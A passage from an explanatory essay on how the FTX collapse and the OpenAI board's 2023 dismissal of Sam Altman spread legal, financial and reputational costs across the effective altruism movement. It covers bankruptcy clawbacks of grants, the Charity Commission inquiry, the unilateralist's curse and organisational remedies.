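| 5% | $22 million | $111,000 |
| 1% | $111 million | $556,000 |

An engineer whose software start-up closes quietly belongs in the bottom row or below it, so she can usually ignore the last term. A company that holds customers' deposits is more likely to fail in a way that attracts news coverage.

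Diversification can't remove this loss, because the loss lowers the average result and diversification only makes results less variable. The loss also grows with the number of members. If 5% of failures become scandals and each scandal costs every other member $50,000, one bet does an expected $2,250 of damage to each of them. The bet is worth making in a community with 400 other members, but not in one with 500. If every member makes such a bet, the gains grow in proportion to the number of members, but the damage grows roughly with its square. This assumes that a scandal hurts each member as much in a big movement as in a small one. The public may be slower to blame a large and varied movement for one person's conduct, and a second scandal in the same year may do less damage than the first.

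### How bankruptcy law reaches innocent grantees

Title 11 of the United States Code lets the people in charge of a bankrupt company's estate take back some of the payments the company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, so that they can share the money among its creditors. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, so this period covered every grant the FTX Future Fund had made.

The estate can argue that the company made a payment to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. It can also allege constructive fraud, which requires no bad intention. For that, it has to show that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was insolvent at the time, or was in certain other kinds of financial trouble. A donor receives no such value for a gift, so a charity may have to repay a grant from an insolvent company even if nobody at either organisation was dishonest.

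Recipients who acted in good faith have a defence, but it protects them only up to the value they gave in return. *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers*, a guide from the American Bankruptcy Institute, gives the example of someone who in good faith pays $300,000 for a house worth $1 million, from a seller who then goes bankrupt. The estate can undo the sale, but the buyer has a claim on the house for the $300,000. A charity that spent FTX's money on researchers' salaries gave value to the researchers, and perhaps to the world, but it is hard to argue that it gave any to FTX.

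Congress added an exception for charitable gifts in 1998. It protects gifts of up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, and larger ones if the donor usually gave that much. But it covers only gifts from individuals, so it doesn't protect gifts from the FTX companies, and it doesn't apply if the donor meant to cheat creditors.

Estates can often bring such claims under state law too. Most states have adopted a uniform act that generally allows four years for them, according to *Chapter V Affirmative Defenses*, a legal reference text. A charity may therefore still face a claim two years after receiving a gift.

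### What the estate demanded and what grantees repaid

The court-appointed FTX Examiner (2024) reported that the estate's lawyers reviewed more than 1,200 donations and contacted over 300 non-profits, which had received more than $200 million in total. The lawyers started with the largest gifts and concluded that the smallest were not worth the cost of recovering. By March 2024, more than 50 non-profits had repaid about $70 million, roughly a third of the total, without a lawsuit. Organisations that cooperated less received formal demands for documents.

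The examiner's report also shows why the estate had a claim. FTX had publicly promised its foundation at least 1% of its fee revenue, but the foundation's grants came from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the company's own. Grantees could not easily have known this.

The process also affected small grantees. In a forum post titled *FTX Examiner Report*, Open Philanthropy's lawyers said they knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received letters. If a lawyer charges $1,000 an hour, 50 hours of work would cost more than any of these grants, so neither side had much to gain from a lawsuit. But a researcher who had lived on the grant for a year could not be sure that the estate would decide against suing.

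Effective Ventures made the largest known repayment within the movement. It was a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and nine other projects. The British charity returned $4.2 million. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that the American charity had agreed to return more than $22.5 million and that FTX had asked the court to approve the settlement. The total of $26.8 million equalled everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. They kept some smaller gifts from 2018 and 2019, which were older than the two-year look-back period.

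Some of the $26.8 million settlement came from unspent FTX money. The rest came from other donors, who agreed to let their gifts pay for it. Those donors had lost nothing when FTX failed, but they gave up the chance to fund other projects.

**Other grantees.** On 13 May 2024 the FTX estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). Lightcone said it had received about $4 million and had spent almost all of it before the collapse. It said the estate had refused its offer of a large part of its remaining assets and cash. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, gave back everything it had received, according to *BERI returns all FTX funds*. One commenter called this the right decision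 ethically and strategically.

These repayments went to people FTX owed, and many grantees thought they had no right to keep the money. For the movement and FTX's customers together, the waste was in legal fees, staff time and half-finished projects, not the repayments themselves.

Grantees also had to wait to find out whether the estate would sue them. It had until November 2024 to file lawsuits and apparently did not extend this deadline, according to *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* (Molly, 2025). A letter demanding money did not pause the time limit. Recipients abroad may have to wait longer. One in New Zealand was waiting for that country's six-year limit to pass, though he thought a claim was unlikely.

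### The Charity Commission's inquiry

The regulator for England and Wales opened a formal inquiry into the British charity on 19 December 2022, a month after the charity told it about FTX's bankruptcy. Two of the charity's trustees had ties to FTX. One ran the FTX Foundation, and the other was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The regulator wanted to know whether the charity's money was safe and whether the trustees had handled these conflicts of interest properly.

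The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), published seventeen months later, found that the remaining trustees had acted "diligently and quickly". They had set aside the charity's £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money and obtained legal protection from the National Crime Agency in case it was criminal property. The inquiry found no evidence that the two trustees had acted against the charity's interests or that the charity had mismanaged conflicts of interest over FTX's grants.

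The inquiry did find weaknesses. People could not always tell whether the two trustees were speaking for the charity or for FTX's foundation. The charity had not required new trustees to declare possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, and it had not followed its own financial policies consistently as its income grew. Both trustees resigned during the inquiry. The Charity Commission said in its press release that the charity was now on a "surer footing".

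Zach Robinson, who became head of Effective Ventures' American charity in January 2023, described the effects of the FTX fraud in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024). A law firm interviewed dozens of people and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud, but its investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. The unpaid boards met for an hour twice a week for many months, and every member of both has since left. Some projects had also spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they had in effect used money that belonged to the whole organisation.

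### How blame spreads to similar organisations

Charities with no legal connection to FTX could still lose donors and recruits. *Undeserved Loss* (Jonsson, Greve and Fujiwara-Greve, 2009), the best-known study of how such blame spreads, examined withdrawals from Swedish mutual funds after the press reported three scandals at the insurance company Skandia. In one, close relatives of Skandia's top managers had rented apartments very cheaply. Skandia's fund management company had done nothing wrong.

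Customers took their money out of Skandia's funds anyway. They also withdrew money from fund companies owned by other, innocent insurers, according to a summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Skandia scandal whose fault*. Those companies shared neither an owner nor a name with Skandia, so customers seem to have judged them by the kind of company that owned them. Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015), who extended this research to investors' reactions to financial misconduct, quote the original study's phrase for this, a "contagion of judgment".

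Some of these withdrawals may have been reasonable, since customers could suspect that similar insurers had similar practices. The study also covers only one country and one industry, and moving savings to another fund is easier than finding another charity that does the same work. But donors react strongly to wrongdoing by charities. In cases from 1995 to 2002, a non-profit's annual donations fell by an estimated 42% when newspapers reported that its top managers had embezzled money.

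Nobody has measured how much of that reaction spreads to innocent charities. If a tenth of it did, 200 charities with donations of $2 million each would together lose about $17 million a year. The venture with a 10% chance of returning $20 million would then be a bad bet for the movement if about one failure in fifteen became a scandal.

### Opinion before and after FTX

FTX's collapse could not lower most people's opinion of effective altruism because they had never heard of it. In 2022, before the collapse, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 6,130 American adults whether they knew the term. About 7% said they did, but only 2.6% passed a stricter test. In surveys after the collapse, awareness was still low and there was little sign that public opinion had changed.

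This is weaker evidence than it sounds. In a survey of that size, 2.6% is about 160 people. Comparing 160 such people before a scandal with 160 after it will reliably detect only a change in average opinion of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. A smaller drop could go unnoticed and still matter to charities that depend on those people. The public's average opinion is also a poor guide to the views of donors, officials and journalists, who were more likely to have followed the story.

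The reaction among members of the movement was clearer. When Rethink Priorities surveyed them in December 2022, their satisfaction with the community had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale. More than 30% said they had lost substantial trust in its public figures or leaders. Still, 47% thought the community had responded well, and 21% disagreed. These answers probably understate the damage, since people who had left in disgust were less likely to take part.

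By 2026 the larger problem was effective altruism's reputation among people who argue about AI policy. Alexander Berger told Smith that the effective altruist label "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point" and that the movement's reputation had taken many hits, though he still agreed with its aim of using evidence to help others as much as possible. Smith observed that Coefficient Giving's links to the movement gave it a head start on AI safety but also helped make it a target for people in the AI industry who think safety fears are overblown.

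Critics who attacked the movement that September often treated separate organisations as one. Bass, for example, linked grant-makers, evaluators and journalists through their shared funders. Two famous past scandals make the movement easier to attack, though FTX cannot explain all of the hostility, because AI safety groups were by then asking for laws that would cost companies a great deal.

### The OpenAI board

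The second of those scandals began on 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, three of the four directors who had voted to remove him, then left the board.

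Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, whose 2017 grant had given Karnofsky a seat on the same board, and McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. Critics, including the investor Vinod Khosla, blamed the dismissal on the movement's beliefs about AI. In their view, the directors had risked a company worth tens of billions of dollars because they feared its technology.

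There is little evidence that effective altruism led OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman. Two of the four directors who voted for the dismissal, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, were not known as effective altruists. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. Helen Toner, who also voted for the dismissal, later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board. The movement's influence helps to explain why Toner and the fourth director, Tasha McCauley, were on the board, and the dismissal would have failed without their votes, but this doesn't show that the movement's influence was why they voted for it.

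The dispute over motives made little practical difference to other members. Many people in the industry concluded that effective altruists were unreliable directors, and members who had hoped to influence AI companies from the inside had to contend with that belief, even though they had taken no part in the decision and most had learned about it from the news.

### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse affects any decision that one member of a group can make on everyone's behalf, and it makes a harmful project more likely to find a funder. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, who named the curse, imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. If the most optimistic scientist publishes the discovery, it becomes public even if the others object. This can happen even when all the scientists mean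 well and judge carefully.

Suppose an action would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each person who could take it makes an independent estimate of its value, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and acts if the estimate is above zero. One person will wrongly act 16% of the time. If N people could act, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.84ᴺ.

| People who could act | Chance that someone takes the harmful action | Estimate each should require to keep the chance at 16% |
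|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 97% | 1.4 |

The last column shows one remedy, in which each member requires stronger evidence than someone deciding alone would. Members can do this without talking to one another. The higher standard does little harm in the example, because if the action were good (+1), at least one of 20 independent people would still almost certainly act. But people who use the same sources make the same errors. In the extreme case, all 20 make the same estimate and are no more likely to make a mistake than one person. The higher standard would then reduce the chance that they take a good action from 84% to 35%. Members therefore need to know how independent their judgements are before they can decide how cautious to be.

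The portfolio argument worsens the unilateralist's curse when it leads people to act on their own estimates and leave the rest of the community to absorb the losses. At Effective Ventures, any project could accept money that exposed the others to legal claims. If each of its eleven projects and three independent researchers had a 2% chance a year of accepting money from a disastrous donor, there would be about a 25% chance each year that at least one of them did. A project that had refused such a donor would still share the legal risk.

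The OpenAI dismissal fits less well because the directors needed a majority, so no single optimist could act alone. But four directors acting together could put the whole movement's reputation at risk, and nobody else in the movement had a vote.

### Consultation, separation and public distance

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their information or follow a decision of the whole group. Consultation works best for public acts in the movement's name, such as an open letter or a campaign, where a few calls may reveal an objection the organisers had missed. It works badly for secret decisions. OpenAI's directors could hardly ask other charities whether to dismiss Altman, and witnesses at Bankman-Fried's trial said only four people knew of the fraud. If consultation gives every member a veto, the most pessimistic member decides, and useful but unpopular projects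 never start.

Charities can also check their donors, as Effective Ventures now does for anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Robinson thinks these checks would probably not have uncovered FTX's fraud, because the commercial database they use relies mainly on known legal cases and reports of misconduct. An expert financial audit might have uncovered it, but few charities can demand one from a donor. A charity could instead leave a large gift from a volatile company unspent until the look-back period has passed. With a $1 million grant, waiting would delay two years of work, and in most cases no lawsuit would have followed.

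In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that its projects would become legally independent organisations, so that a claim against one would no longer reach the assets of the others. If each project had the same 2% yearly chance of causing a legal disaster, a typical project's yearly risk of suffering one would fall from 25% to 2%. The movement would have as many bad donors as before, but each would do less legal damage.

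Projects that separate lose the savings from sharing lawyers, accountants and office staff, and they need more trustees. Eleven organisations with five trustees each need 55, while in 2024 the two Effective Ventures boards had seven members between them. Robinson found it hard to recruit even those seven, partly because the work was stressful and open to public criticism. Separation still seems worth the expense for projects with very different attitudes to legal risk, but it protects their reputations much less, since Swedish savers punished fund companies that had no legal connection to Skandia.

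Keeping quiet can limit a group's legal risk but further damage its reputation. On its lawyers' advice, Effective Ventures at first required staff to get approval for any public comment on FTX. A careless sentence from one project could have cost all of its projects money. Robinson acknowledges that the silence probably left some members feeling dismissed or suspecting that leaders were hiding something. The charity substantially relaxed the rule in February 2023, after the period when people most wanted an explanation.

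Organisations can also stop using the movement's name. This is easiest for a group whose work makes sense without it, such as a laboratory that tests AI models, and it may help with officials who know effective altruism only from the FTX trial. But the group may lose volunteers and donors who found it through the movement, and if it denies obvious links, it will look evasive when somebody traces its funding. Berger has taken a middle course. He stresses that many of his staff come from outside effective altruism, including vaccine developers who just want better vaccines, but he says openly that Coefficient Giving still pays for much of the movement's infrastructure.
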